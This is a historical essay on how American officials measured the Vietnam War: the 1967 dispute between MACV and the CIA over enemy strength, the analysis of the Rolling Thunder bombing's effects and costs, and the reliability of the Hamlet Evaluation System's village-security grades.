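Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, needed a figure for a national estimate that all the agencies could accept. In September he sent Carver to Saigon with a team that included Adams. Carver cabled on September 10 that MACV would accept no total above 298,000, apparently on Westmoreland's orders and with encouragement from Robert Komer, who now ran pacification in South Vietnam. The next day MACV's intelligence chief, General Phillip Davidson, called his figures a "final offer". Komer told Carver that quantifying the irregulars "would produce a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". According to Allen, Komer added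 over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point", because someone in the State Department would leak it. Komer had complained at a White House meeting in March, however, that MACV was underestimating the enemy.

After three days of argument, Carver gave way. On September 14 the agencies agreed on a military total of 249,000, a separate figure of 85,000 for political cadre, and no figure for the militia. Adams called the process "rug bazaar bargaining". He and Komer later said that Helms had ordered Carver to settle. Carver denied it. Helms did not remember giving such an order, but said in 1992 that Carver already knew he thought it "didn't mean a damn" which figures they agreed on. Helms was also in a worse fight with the military over the bombing of the North, and Ford suggests that he wanted to preserve good relations. None of Ford's explanations for Carver's retreat involves new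 evidence about the Viet Cong.

Ford was a career CIA officer, and he concludes that the agency's estimates were considerably more accurate than MACV's. But his evidence for the ceiling includes statements by MACV officers. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the figures in Saigon, later admitted to Allen that "of course" he had not believed them. The historian Edwin Moïse's annotated guide to the controversy lists further testimony. One MACV analyst swore that he was ordered in the late summer of 1967 to lower his estimates of enemy supply units. A CIA analyst who went to Saigon that December found that pressure from the command was also pushing down the figures for Viet Cong recruitment, one of the terms in the crossover calculation.

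### MACV's case for leaving the militia out

MACV argued that the militia were part-time, hard to classify and of little military importance, and that the evidence on them was thin. Komer described them as "low-grade part-time hamlet self-defense forces". R. Jack Smith, the head of the CIA's analysts, also defended the compromise. He thought insisting on the higher figure would have been "simplistic and intellectually dishonest", since the evidence for it was "spongy".

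MACV's argument had merit, because a total that counts a village militiaman and a North Vietnamese infantryman as equals is a poor measure of an army's strength in battle. Counting too broadly can also make a commander too cautious. The New Republic's *How We Lost*, which argues that Americans gave enemy-strength figures far too much weight, gives the example of the Union general George McClellan, who believed outside Richmond in 1862 that Robert E. Lee had 200,000 men, when Lee had about 90,000, and failed to press his attack.

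But the militia were not harmless. After the Saigon meeting, Carver protested that evidence of irregulars in combat kept arriving. The CIA's Saigon station pointed out that Viet Cong civilians did much of the work that uniformed troops did on the allied side, so comparing the two armies' totals was misleading in any case. MACV could have met its own objection by listing the militia separately, or it could have recalculated its earlier totals without them. Instead, after the September agreement, it announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. Only the older figure included militia, so the public could not tell how much of the decline had happened on the battlefield.

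### The November estimate

The finished estimate, which a library database lists as CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), appeared on November 13. An interim paper, *SNIE 14.3 1 67*, had given no figures for guerrillas, militia, support troops or political cadre. Those figures were due in the finished estimate, which included only some of them.

| Group | November 1967 estimate | Other figures |
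|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 118,000 | Adams thought this probably too low |
| Administrative service troops | At least 35,000–40,000 | Adams thought this probably too low |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | Adams wanted an upper limit of at least 120,000 |
| Self-defense militia | No figure | About 120,000 in a MACV draft of September 1967 |
| Political cadre | No figure | 75,000–85,000 (MACV); at least 100,000 (Adams) |
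| Assault Youth (Viet Cong youth units) and civilian laborers | No figure | Roughly 30,000 (Adams) |

The first three rows add up to between 223,000 and 248,000. With MACV's figures for militia and political cadre, the range becomes 418,000 to 453,000. With Adams's figures for guerrillas, cadre and the last row, the total is about 525,000, in line with his conclusion that the true number was "something over half a million".

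The guerrilla figure shows how much judgment the estimate required. Viet Cong documents from early 1966 listed 170,000 to 180,000 guerrillas. The drafters called this "almost certainly exaggerated", because the communists sometimes counted other groups as guerrillas and because local officials might have reported inaccurately. Adams had seen no direct evidence of false reports, though he conceded that some officials probably inflated their numbers, as Diem's province chiefs had inflated their hamlet counts.

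Adams then tested the lower estimate of 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas. If there had previously been 170,000, then 47 to 59 percent of them had gone. Over roughly the same period, the Saigon government's figures showed the population under Viet Cong control falling by only 31 percent, from about 3.4 million to 2.3 million. Those who left were disproportionately children and old people, whom the Viet Cong did not normally recruit as guerrillas. The larger drop in guerrillas was still possible, since they were also dying and moving into regular units. But the drafters admitted that they could not tell how many of their losses the Viet Cong had replaced, so they had little basis for an upper limit as low as 90,000.

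The evidence was weak enough to justify a wide range, or two totals with the reasons for each. The negotiators instead settled on a single low total because of what a higher one would have implied about the war. The estimate explained that its categories had changed and stated that the enemy's whole organization was considerably larger than the military force. But its conclusions and main table showed at most 208,000 regulars and guerrillas, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 troops in the July 1966 estimate. Adams wrote that the paper "encourages self delusion". The day after it came out, Helms told Johnson that he had considered not publishing it.

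### What Tet settled

The drafters expected the enemy to carry on a protracted war "at greatly reduced levels". The Tet Offensive proved them wrong eleven weeks later. It did not show which total was right, since an army of either 250,000 or 600,000 could have sent 70,000 men against the cities. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the attacks showed that the agreed figures were "essentially in the right ball park". The political scientist James Wirtz went further and suggested that MACV had counted too many combat troops, an idea that Moïse calls "preposterous". The failure to follow up is weak evidence for either total, because the attackers had lost heavily and village militia may have been of little use in a battle for a distant city. That limited use would support MACV's view of the militia's fighting value, but not its total.

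Washington would not have learned the date or plan of the offensive from a higher estimate of enemy strength. On December 8, the CIA's Saigon station reported that captured documents called for coordinated attacks throughout South Vietnam. Carver, who had argued for a higher estimate in September, told the White House a week later that the station's assumptions seemed questionable.

In March 1968 the New York Times reported the underestimate, based on documents that Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, had leaked. The CIA went back to higher totals after Tet, but in May Westmoreland was still resisting any count that included the militia.

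### The CBS trial and McNamara's testimony

Adams left the CIA and made his charges public in Harper's magazine in 1975. In January 1982 CBS broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy*, a documentary that drew on his research. TIME's *When the Camera Blinks* quoted its allegation of a "conspiracy at the highest levels of American military intelligence" to deceive Johnson and the public. Westmoreland sued for $120 million, and the trial opened in October 1984. The New York Times' *CBS-Westmoreland Trial* (1984) explained that he had to prove malice as well as falsity. Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, who had been Westmoreland's intelligence chief until mid-1967, testified for CBS. Westmoreland withdrew the suit in February 1985, before the jury could decide, and CBS said it did not consider him unpatriotic or disloyal.

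Moïse judges that the program showed the estimates were deliberately distorted but had too little basis for its assumption that the distortion had misled the White House. The 1967 documents support him. Johnson's advisers knew about the dispute and worried that the public would learn of it, and his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, had warned the president that reporters would seize on the earlier underestimate.

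McNamara also knew that the figures were doubtful. In April 1967 he asked the CIA, which had no organized program for counting enemy troops, to send him regular estimates independent of MACV's. His draft memorandum of May 19, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V*, still used MACV's total of 287,000. He does not appear in Ford's account of the September bargaining.

McNamara and his former deputy Paul Nitze both testified at the trial. Nitze had also doubted MACV's figures, but in 1965 and 1966 he thought they were too high rather than too low, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). McNamara said on December 6, 1984, that he had never felt Westmoreland would deceive him or Johnson about enemy numbers. If Westmoreland had, he added, according to The Christian Science Monitor, "it wouldn't make any difference because I believed the war couldn't be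 won militarily." He had come close to telling Johnson this in October 1966, but he had not told the public. A writer for The New York Review of Books who followed the trial could not tell whether McNamara had helped Westmoreland's reputation for truth, because the damage McNamara had done to his own was so distracting.

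## Measuring the bombing of North Vietnam

The CIA and the military also disagreed in 1967 about the bombing of North Vietnam, though less about the figures than about what the figures meant. The campaign, code-named Rolling Thunder, ran from March 1965 to November 1968. The Pentagon knew how many aircraft had flown and how many tons of bombs they had dropped, and photographs showed which bridges and oil tanks they had hit. It was much harder to tell whether the bombing affected the war in the South.

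### The theory of gradual pressure

Johnson's civilian advisers wanted to increase the bombing slowly. According to the Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*, pilots began with a few targets in the south of the country and gradually moved north toward more valuable ones, so that Hanoi would always have more to lose by continuing the war. Washington could speed up the bombing, slow it down or offer to stop it. Officials apparently accepted the military's view that a gradual campaign would put less pressure on Hanoi than a heavy one, but they thought heavy bombing was much more likely to widen the war.

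The bombing could work either by convincing Hanoi's leaders that the insurgency was doing them too much harm or by cutting the flow of men and supplies to the South. The government gave the public the second reason, although the first was the real purpose at the start. By mid-1965 Hanoi's position had, if anything, hardened, and another volume of the Pentagon Papers describes its rejection of a brief bombing pause in May. Officials then began to rely on the supply argument among themselves too, partly because it helped them resist demands to bomb the cities.

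Both versions depend on a chain of effects. Aircraft fly and drop bombs, the bombs destroy something, and the loss leaves North Vietnam short of something it needs. The shortage then either reduces what reaches the South or persuades Hanoi to settle. The available measures mostly covered the early steps in this chain.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties (flights by single aircraft) | American effort | Whether the bombs hit anything |
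| Tons of bombs dropped | American effort | Whether the bombs hit anything of value |
| Targets destroyed | Physical damage | Whether North Vietnam needed, repaired or replaced them |
| Dollar value of damage | The cost of repair | Foreign aid, and any effect on the fighting |
| Trucks destroyed | Some of the losses on the way south | How many trucks got through |

No measure in the table covers Hanoi's decisions. From the late summer of 1965, McNamara received a joint monthly appraisal from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. By the end of that year, the appraisal listed 12 locomotives, 819 freight cars, 805 trucks and hundreds of bridges as destroyed or damaged. It also stated that the damage to bridges had "neither stopped nor curtailed movement of military supplies", because the North Vietnamese used fords, ferries and pontoons instead.

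### What officials expected

In November 1964 the Joint Chiefs recommended a "sharp knock" against the North's military assets instead of slowly rising pressure. Around the same time, an interagency group concluded that American success would depend mainly on Hanoi's will and less on its capabilities, according to *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study based on the Pentagon Papers.

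The Joint Chiefs' staff had rehearsed such a campaign in two war games, SIGMA I in April 1964 and SIGMA II in September. Teams of officials and officers played the governments involved, and a control group decided the results of their moves. Gradual pressure failed to make Hanoi give up in either game. In SIGMA II, whose players included McGeorge Bundy and General LeMay, the team playing Hanoi answered the bombing by sending more men south, and the American side had to commit ground troops. The players also found that North Vietnam, a farming country, had few targets whose loss would hurt it badly.

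These games could not reveal what Hanoi would do, because Americans were making its moves. But officials who tried to think like Hanoi quickly found a good response to gradual bombing, and the administration still had no way to counter it when it began Rolling Thunder six months later.

McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, saw the same problem in April 1965. "If anything, the strikes to date have hardened their attitude," he wrote in a memorandum quoted in Time's *Pentagon Papers*. He predicted that pressure to stop the bombing would grow and that the United States would have to send more and more troops without much improving its chances. He proposed heavier bombing as the remedy.

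Others were more hopeful that bombing could cut supplies. According to a national intelligence estimate of July 1965, a wider campaign, including attacks on oil and on military targets around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, might prevent an increase in large-scale Viet Cong operations. In January 1966 Admiral Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, predicted that a properly executed program would either force Hanoi to negotiate or deprive the insurgency of supplies. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee study found no evidence that any major intelligence agency expected bombing to reduce Hanoi's support for the war below its existing level.

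### The oil campaign of 1966

The attack on North Vietnam's oil came closest to a proper test of the supply theory, because its supporters said in advance what it would do. North Vietnam had no oil fields or refineries, so it imported all its fuel, nearly all through Haiphong. It kept 97 percent of its storage capacity at 13 sites, four of which American aircraft had hit by November 1965. The Joint Chiefs argued that destroying the rest would damage Hanoi's ability to move war supplies more than an attack on any other single target system, and that the oil system had very little ability to recover. Walt Rostow supported the plan, citing the results of attacks on German oil in the Second World War.

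In March 1966 McNamara recommended striking most of the main oil storage sites. The CIA estimated in early June that losing the main sites would not in itself stop Hanoi from supporting essential war activities. Johnson approved the attacks after long hesitation, and they began on June 29. In July McNamara told Sharp that Johnson wanted the complete "strangulation" of the oil system and that Sharp should not feel limited in the number of sorties he used for it.

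The campaign was very successful when measured by targets destroyed. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that aircraft had destroyed 70 percent of the capacity at the large fuel storage sites by the end of July. Total storage had fallen from about 185,000 metric tons to 75,000. But later estimates in the Pentagon Papers show that the North Vietnamese were moving their fuel.

| Remaining storage capacity | End of July 1966 | End of 1966 |
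|---|---|---|
| Large sites | About 50,000 tons | About 26,000 tons |
| Medium and small dispersed sites | About 25,000 tons | 58,000–68,000 tons |
| Total | About 75,000 tons | 84,000–94,000 tons |

Capacity at the large sites again fell by almost half in those five months, but total capacity rose. Some of the rise may reflect sites the Americans had only just found. Because the oil docks at Haiphong were wrecked, tankers anchored offshore and unloaded into barges, usually at night, and more fuel arrived already in drums. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept reporting the percentage of storage destroyed without directly relating it to what North Vietnam needed or could import.

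In September the two intelligence agencies agreed that there was "no evidence yet of any shortage" of oil in North Vietnam. The flow of men and supplies south had not slowed. Trucks on the supply routes through Laos used less than 5 percent of North Vietnam's oil, so even if the campaign had cut the total supply by 90 percent, Hanoi could have kept those trucks running with half of what remained. The communist forces in South Vietnam needed no fuel from the North.

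McNamara told the Air Force and Navy how far the results had fallen short of their forecasts. In January 1967 he told senators that oil imports were probably about as high as they would have been without the strikes on the docks. He added that he could not contemplate any bombing that would significantly reduce the flow to the South. *The Air Force in Vietnam* (Van Staaveren, 1969) records that he also testified early that year that air operations over both Vietnams were producing "good results".

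An important weakness of the test was that North Vietnam had started dispersing its fuel in the summer of 1965, about a year before the main strikes, and the American press had discussed the bombing plan openly. An earlier surprise attack might have caused real shortages for a time, but these would have been less likely to stop the trucks going south, because the trucks needed so little fuel.

### What the forces in the South needed

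The supply theory suited a war between industrial armies. In 1965 modern industry produced about 12 percent of North Vietnam's national income of $1.6 billion. The country's workshops made only simple weapons such as mortars and grenades, and the Soviet Union and China supplied the heavy equipment. The communist troops in the South found most of what they needed locally, and they avoided combat when supplies were low. In March 1967 Westmoreland estimated that their main battalions could fight one day in thirty.

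That August, McNamara told the Senate that these forces needed about 15 tons of outside supplies a day, apart from food. If he was right, the whole force was importing little more than the 12 tons a day that General Goodpaster's planners had allowed one North Vietnamese division for routine tasks. McNamara said a few trucks could carry the supplies even if the forces needed five times as much.

The roads could carry much more traffic than they did. In October 1966 McNamara wrote that they would remain adequate even if the bombing cut their capacity by a third and the fighting doubled. This implies that existing traffic used no more than a third of their capacity. Pilots could therefore destroy hundreds of bridges and block roads every week without causing shortages for the forces in the South.

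### The price of a dollar of damage

The CIA also calculated what the United States was spending to cause the damage. Its cost figures included lost aircraft, bombs and the direct expense of each flight, but not the maintenance of air bases and carriers. It measured the damage by estimating what North Vietnam would have to pay to repair or replace its losses.

| | 1965 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties | 55,000 | 148,000 |
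| Bombs dropped | 33,000 tons | 128,000 tons |
| Aircraft lost | 171 | 318 |
| Direct American cost | $460 million | $1,247 million |
| Damage to North Vietnam | $70 million | $130 million |
| American cost per dollar of damage | $6.60 | $9.60 |
| Damage per sortie | About $1,270 | About $880 |
| Communist aid to North Vietnam | $420 million | $730 million |

A sortie cost about $8,400 in both years. The ratio worsened because the average sortie did about 30 percent less damage, as pilots ran out of large targets and attacked smaller, more scattered ones. Enthoven's "flat-of-the-curve" argument about nuclear warheads also applied to the bombing.

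The $9.60 figure does not by itself prove that the bombing was a bad bargain. In 1966 the damage came to about 8 percent of North Vietnam's annual income, while the cost was well under 1 percent of America's, so the United States could have kept paying for years. The calculation also left out indirect losses, such as poorer harvests, smaller fish catches and labor diverted to repairs, which the CIA considered the main economic harm. It left out the dead and wounded too, which the CIA estimated at 13,000 in 1965 and about 24,000 in 1966, most of them civilians. A Pentagon paper of November 1966 put the American cost of the interdiction campaign at $250 million a month or more, over twice the CIA's monthly average for the year.

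The last row of the table is stronger evidence against the theory. Economic aid from the Soviet Union, China and eastern Europe averaged about $100 million a year before the bombing and reached $275 million in 1966. The increase alone exceeded that year's $94 million of economic damage. Hanoi also used the oil strikes to ask its allies for more aid.

In the November paper, which the Pentagon Papers quote at length, McNamara's staff applied marginal analysis to the sorties. Bombing had forced the enemy to drive at night, but it had already done so in 1965 with fewer than half as many sorties. It had also forced Hanoi to assign about 300,000 more people to its transport routes, but recent increases in bombing had not raised that number. Only the destruction of vehicles and cargo still rose roughly in line with the number of sorties, and these losses had no noticeable effect on the fighting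 in the South. This reasoning justified some bombing but not the latest increases.

### The JASON scientists

The November paper repeated much of what a group of scientists had told McNamara that summer. Four of them, George Kistiakowsky and Carl Kaysen of Harvard and Jerome Wiesner and Jerrold Zacharias of MIT, had offered to study the technical side of the war. McNamara accepted in April 1966 and suggested that they examine, among other things, a fence across the infiltration trails. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that worked for the Pentagon, ran the project through JASON, its division for studies by outside scientists. In June, 47 scientists met at Wellesley, Massachusetts, for ten days of secret briefings from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. They split into four groups, later joined by 20 of the institute's staff, and delivered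 their reports at the end of August.

The group that studied the bombing compared the intelligence agencies' figures on damage, foreign aid, transport and infiltration with the campaign's two aims. It collected no new data in North Vietnam. It concluded that by July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. The bombing had caused about $86 million in damage, while Hanoi had received between $250 million and $400 million in aid in 1965 alone. The scientists accepted that political limits on targets had made the bombing less effective, but did not think these limits fully explained its failure. They saw no sign that Hanoi's will had weakened, and noted from past wars that a direct attack on a society tends to unite it behind its government.

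The scientists also found that analysts were evaluating the bombing and the ground war separately. Intelligence reports tabulated the damage but did not relate it to Hanoi's ability or willingness to continue the war in the South, so officials had to judge that relationship themselves. The scientists wrote that they had no firm basis for saying whether "any feasible level of effort" would achieve the American aims.

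"No measurable effect" is a weaker claim than "no effect", as the Joint Chiefs pointed out in November. They argued that infiltration should be compared with what would have occurred without the bombing. Infiltration had risen during Rolling Thunder, but the American army in the South had grown at the same time, and Hanoi was sending men to fight it. The number of American troops was therefore a confounder, a factor that affected the apparent result of the bombing, so comparing infiltration before and after the bombing began could mislead in either direction. The oil evidence partly avoids this problem because the analysts looked for an earlier effect of the bombing, an oil shortage, and did not find one.

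*An Evaluation of the Effects of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam*, by the Joint Chiefs' staff, argued that Southeast Asia was a single conflict and that nobody could properly judge the air campaign apart from the war in the South. The JASON scientists had also complained about separating the two, but they thought evidence for the connection was missing, while the Chiefs' staff treated it as certain.

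The reports greatly influenced McNamara. He met the scientists in Washington on August 30 and flew to Massachusetts a week later to hear more. In his October memorandum to Johnson he recommended holding the bombing at its existing level. George Carver of the CIA agreed that extra sorties against the roads had little value, but he thought that closing Haiphong and continuously cutting the railroads from China could still have a significant effect.

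### The McNamara Line

Instead of more bombing, the scientists proposed a barrier of mines and sensors across the infiltration routes just south of the border and in Laos. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had made McNaughton a similar proposal in January 1966. In the JASON version, aircraft would scatter small mines over the foot trails. Acoustic sensors would pick up the explosions when people stepped on the mines, patrol aircraft would monitor the sensors day and night, and bombers would attack wherever the sensors detected movement. Other sensors, placed about a mile apart along the roads, would detect trucks.

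The plan called for 20 million small mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 sensors a month, at a cost of about $800 million a year. The first version could be ready in about a year. The scientists expected the North Vietnamese to learn to cope with the barrier, perhaps quickly, and foresaw a continuing "battle of the barrier" in which each side adapted to the other. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether the barrier worked, because supplies already on the way would hide its effect for some time and the estimates of infiltration were shaky.

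Sharp had said in April that a barrier would take seven or eight divisions and up to four years to build, and he called the new plan impracticable. McNamara appointed a general to manage the project on September 15, about two weeks after receiving the report. He told Johnson that even the threat of an effective barrier could change the war. The Joint Chiefs objected that the barrier had not gone through a cost analysis, an objection McNamara's office usually made to the Chiefs' own proposals. McNamara had stopped trusting forecasts about bombing after the oil campaign, but he accepted a forecast about untried equipment that had less evidence behind it.

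Johnson approved construction of the barrier system in January 1967. Planners expected it to cost about $1.5 billion to build and $740 million a year to run. Near the coast, Marines cleared a strip 600 meters wide and 11 kilometers long between the bases at Gio Linh and Con Thien and began building fortified positions. By November, more than 7,500 Marines were supporting this work. Early in 1968, North Vietnamese troops besieged Khe Sanh, at the western end of the planned line, and overran a nearby camp. The Americans stopped building the physical barrier that October.

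The sensors along the truck routes in Laos went into service, and the Air Force continued the program as Igloo White. The corresponding system for foot trails was never put into service, so the surviving part of the barrier could do little about soldiers who walked south.

The United States now measured results by the number of trucks destroyed. The sensors detected engines, often at night and under trees, and aircrews then had to judge whether they had destroyed what they attacked. They eventually claimed more trucks than the United States estimated North Vietnam owned. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee study reports more cautious figures from a 1969 review for the new Nixon administration. Both the military and the civilian agencies accepted that bombing destroyed 20 to 35 percent of all the supplies moving through Laos and 12 to 14 percent of the trucks observed there.

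The military and civilian agencies disagreed completely about what these losses meant. MACV and the Joint Chiefs thought that the enemy could not replace the supplies, so each load destroyed meant one less for its forces in the South. The CIA and the Secretary of Defense's office thought that those forces needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day and that Hanoi could easily send extra. To deliver 15 loads when bombing destroys a share *d* of them, Hanoi must send 15 / (1 − *d*). That is about 23 loads at a loss of 35 percent and 75 loads, a little over three times as many, at a loss of 80 percent. The civilian agencies believed that existing traffic used less than 15 percent of the roads' capacity. On their assumptions, Hanoi could keep deliveries to the South unchanged even if bombing destroyed many more trucks.

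### McNamara before the Senate

By the summer of 1967 the Joint Chiefs wanted to strike many of the remaining targets and to close the ports. Senator John Stennis's Preparedness Subcommittee, which was sympathetic to the military, began hearings on August 9. The same day, Johnson added 16 of the Chiefs' targets to the bombing program, including six within ten miles of Hanoi. Generals and admirals testified first. McNamara appeared on August 25 and argued that wider bombing would not achieve what they wanted.

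McNamara first addressed the complaint that civilian officials had protected the enemy's important targets. He said that the Joint Chiefs had recommended strikes on 359 fixed targets and that the administration had approved 302 of them, or 84 percent. The argument was weak because it gave every target equal weight. The remaining 57 included the port of Haiphong, which General Wheeler had called the most valuable and vulnerable target the Americans had not yet hit.

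McNamara calculated how closing the sea routes, including the port of Haiphong, would affect North Vietnam's imports. The country could import about 14,000 tons a day by all routes and was importing about 5,800. If the United States closed the sea routes completely, roads, railroads and waterways from China could still carry about 8,400 tons. If bombing then cut that capacity in half, 4,200 tons would remain, or 72 percent of what the country was importing. The forces in the South needed only a tiny part of this. McNamara concluded that bombing could not stop their operations unless it virtually annihilated North Vietnam and its people.

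The estimates behind this calculation were uncertain, but they left a wide margin for error. Bombing would have had to eliminate well over 90 percent of the overland capacity before total imports fell to a few hundred tons a day. The Air Force had argued that about 85 percent of war-supporting imports came through Haiphong. McNamara answered that the share arriving by sea mattered less than whether other routes could carry those goods instead. The figures did not measure Hanoi's will, however, and North Vietnam would have suffered from losing more than a quarter of its imports. His case against wider bombing as a way to force a settlement rested on Hanoi's behavior so far and on the risk of war with China or the Soviet Union.

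The subcommittee sided with the military and condemned the administration for ignoring professional advice.

### The case against gradualism

Military leaders accepted that the bombing had failed to achieve its aims but blamed how civilians had run it. In early 1965 the Joint Chiefs had listed 94 targets, and Johnson had approved only a few strikes in the far south. The CIA noted a year later that the restrictions protected almost 80 percent of North Vietnam's modern industry and 75 percent of its population. The Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968* (Cosmas, 2009), describes how Johnson and a few advisers picked targets at their Tuesday lunches, which Wheeler did not regularly attend until October 1967. Cosmas also writes that North Vietnam repaired and replaced its losses fast enough to keep up with the slow escalation. Meanwhile, it built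 a formidable system of guns and missiles with Soviet and Chinese help. The foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002), an Air Force history of the first two years, says the service had never operated with "so many restraints and to so little effect".

The oil campaign lends this view some support, since Hanoi had a year to scatter its fuel. The high number of sorties is also poor evidence that the Americans tried the campaign the Joint Chiefs wanted, because the totals do not reflect the restrictions on targets. In January 1967 Sharp complained that only about 1 percent of some 81,000 sorties had been flown against the Chiefs' numbered targets.

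Johnson lifted many of the limits on the bombing during 1967. American aircraft attacked North Vietnam's main steelworks, its fighter bases and the big bridge at Hanoi, and by late May they had knocked out 87 percent of the country's electrical generating capacity. In December a second JASON study again found no measurable effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war. It concluded that North Vietnam was militarily stronger than before the bombing, because its allies had sent aid worth more than four times the damage. Rostow, who had supported the oil strikes, wrote that year that "we have never held the view that bombing could stop infiltration". He now hoped that the burden of the bombing would help persuade Hanoi to end the war.

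The results of 1967 count against the claim that more targets would have been enough. They are weaker evidence about whether a faster campaign would have worked, because by then Hanoi had had two years to prepare, and nobody can know how it would have reacted to sudden, heavy bombing in 1965. Such a campaign would also have carried a greater risk of war with China, which Johnson badly wanted to avoid. President Richard Nixon mined Haiphong in May 1972, but by then North Vietnamese divisions were attacking with tanks and heavy artillery. They needed far more fuel and ammunition than the forces of 1967, so the effect of the mining in 1972 is a poor guide to what it would have achieved five years earlier.

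## Scoring village security with the Hamlet Evaluation System

By the autumn of 1966 McNamara wanted to put far more effort into pacification and needed a way to tell whether it was working. That year he asked for a system that would grade every hamlet in South Vietnam by the same rules. The CIA designed it, borrowing from a matrix that the Marines used to track their work in the villages. The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) began in January 1967.

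Unlike the hamlet counts of 1962 and 1963, HES could record a loss, because American advisers graded the hamlets again every month.

### Letter grades

The senior American adviser in each district, usually an Army officer, filled in a worksheet for each hamlet, grading it from A to E on a list of indicators. Some concerned security, such as Viet Cong attacks and the hamlet's defense plan, and others concerned development, such as schools, health care and public works. Hamlets under Viet Cong control received no grade and went into a separate category. American staff in the province reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

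The guidelines defined each letter. For education they ran roughly as follows.

| Grade | What the adviser should find |
|---|---|
| A | At least 90 percent of children attend primary school, adults can take literacy classes, and secondary or vocational schooling is within reach |
| B | At least 90 percent of children are enrolled, though attendance may be irregular |
| C | Permanent classrooms are in use, but at least 25 percent of children are not enrolled |
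| D | Some part-time teaching, but no full-time program |
| E | No government schooling |

A hamlet with 80 percent of its children enrolled met the definition of neither B nor C. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, found that the same passage called for schools that were "available" or "accessible" without making clear whether they had to be in the hamlet itself. Education was still one of the easier subjects to grade, because an adviser could count classrooms and pupils. He had nothing to count when he graded how well the government responded to "popular aspirations".

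### Checking the grades

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool directed the study for the Simulmatics Corporation, a private research company under contract to the Army. Starting in August 1967, his teams visited 40 districts in 18 provinces. They usually stayed overnight with the advisers, and they promised them anonymity. Students from Saigon University went separately to 106 hamlets in 28 of those districts and interviewed 543 residents and 66 local officials. The researchers then used these interviews and the HES rules to grade the hamlets themselves, and compared their grades with the advisers' grades.

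The table gives the correlations, where 1 would mean that two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relationship.

| Grades compared with the advisers' | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| From interviews with hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Researchers' own judgment from all the interviews | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| From interviews with residents | 0.07 | Not available | Not available |

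Pool and his team concluded that HES was "basically sound" for tracking the whole country and its districts, and reasonably reliable for security trends. They were less sure about development, and they did not trust individual indicators for individual hamlets.

That verdict was generous. A correlation of 0.53 means that one set of security grades accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in the other. The researchers also relied on how often two grades came within one letter of each other, which is likely to happen by chance when most hamlets receive similar grades, and advisers had given a B or a C to 82 percent of the sample. Their grades came within one letter of the residents' in 69 percent of hamlets, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would have produced 67 percent.

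On the other hand, the narrow range of grades also lowers correlations, and the student interviewers could not safely visit the worst hamlets, where advisers and residents might have agreed more easily. The students talked to only five to seven people in a typical hamlet. Pool and colleagues warned that their own grades were unreliable too, and that they were testing whether observers agreed, since nobody had a true measure of pacification.

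By this comparison the advisers were too optimistic, mainly about development. Their average was more than a letter above the researchers' in seven of the 28 districts, and more than a letter below in only one. The researchers argued that a constant bias would not distort trends, but the bias varied with the adviser. Of the twelve advisers who did not speak Vietnamese, six graded their districts more than a letter too high, compared with one of the sixteen who did. A district's grades could therefore fall because a better-trained officer had arrived. Agreement was also better where the advisory team included a civilian and where the adviser had fewer than 40 hamlets to grade.

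Many advisers could not see enough of their districts to judge for themselves. A third of advisers visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets. Three-quarters named the Vietnamese district chief as a source, and in 70 percent of districts advisers said their only sources besides their own observations were Vietnamese. HES had transferred the grading to Americans, but much of the information still came from local officials of the Saigon government.

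The researchers looked for pressure to report good news and found little. The province officials who wrote the advisers' performance reviews all denied taking HES grades into account. Of the 40 advisers, one said he considered how his superior would receive his grades, and two said a district chief had tried unsuccessfully to make them change some. Grades rose only slightly in most provinces during an adviser's tour. But the researchers could not rule out that advisers did not lower the grades of some hamlets that were getting worse, because the evidence was mostly the officers' own accounts and advisers changed grades less often, up or down, the longer they stayed.

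In 1967 an adviser also had little to gain from high grades, because most headquarters above him paid HES little attention. Pool's team wanted commanders to take the system more seriously, but feared that advisers would interpret the added attention as "a call to show progress". They recommended telling officers explicitly that the Army would judge them on candor and accuracy.

David Donovan, who watched advisers collect the data during his tour in Vietnam, wrote in a 1985 memoir that overworked advisers rushed the job or left it to subordinates, and that they raised their answers over time to feign progress, as the researchers had feared. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, doubt that his experience was typical, because the scores they studied, from the early 1970s, tended to get worse. Even so, advisers could have understated the decline.

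### From 169 questions to one score

McNamara had asked for HES, but he did not choose the formula that later helped to direct air strikes. He left office in February 1968, more than a year before the Pentagon replaced the advisers' letter grades with a computed score. According to Dell and Querubin, the government hired a defense consulting firm to devise a more objective measure after two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets.

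From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some every month and others every quarter, but they no longer assigned the ratings. A mainframe computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and calculated a score from 1 to 5 for each group. It then combined the 19 scores into one overall score, from 1 (or E) for very insecure to 5 (or A) for very secure.

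The computer used Bayes's rule, a formula for revising a probability from new evidence. It first gave a hamlet a 20 percent chance of belonging to each of the five classes. For every question, it had a table showing how likely each answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. It multiplied the starting chances by the likelihoods of the answers given, one question after another, and rescaled the results to add up to 100 percent.

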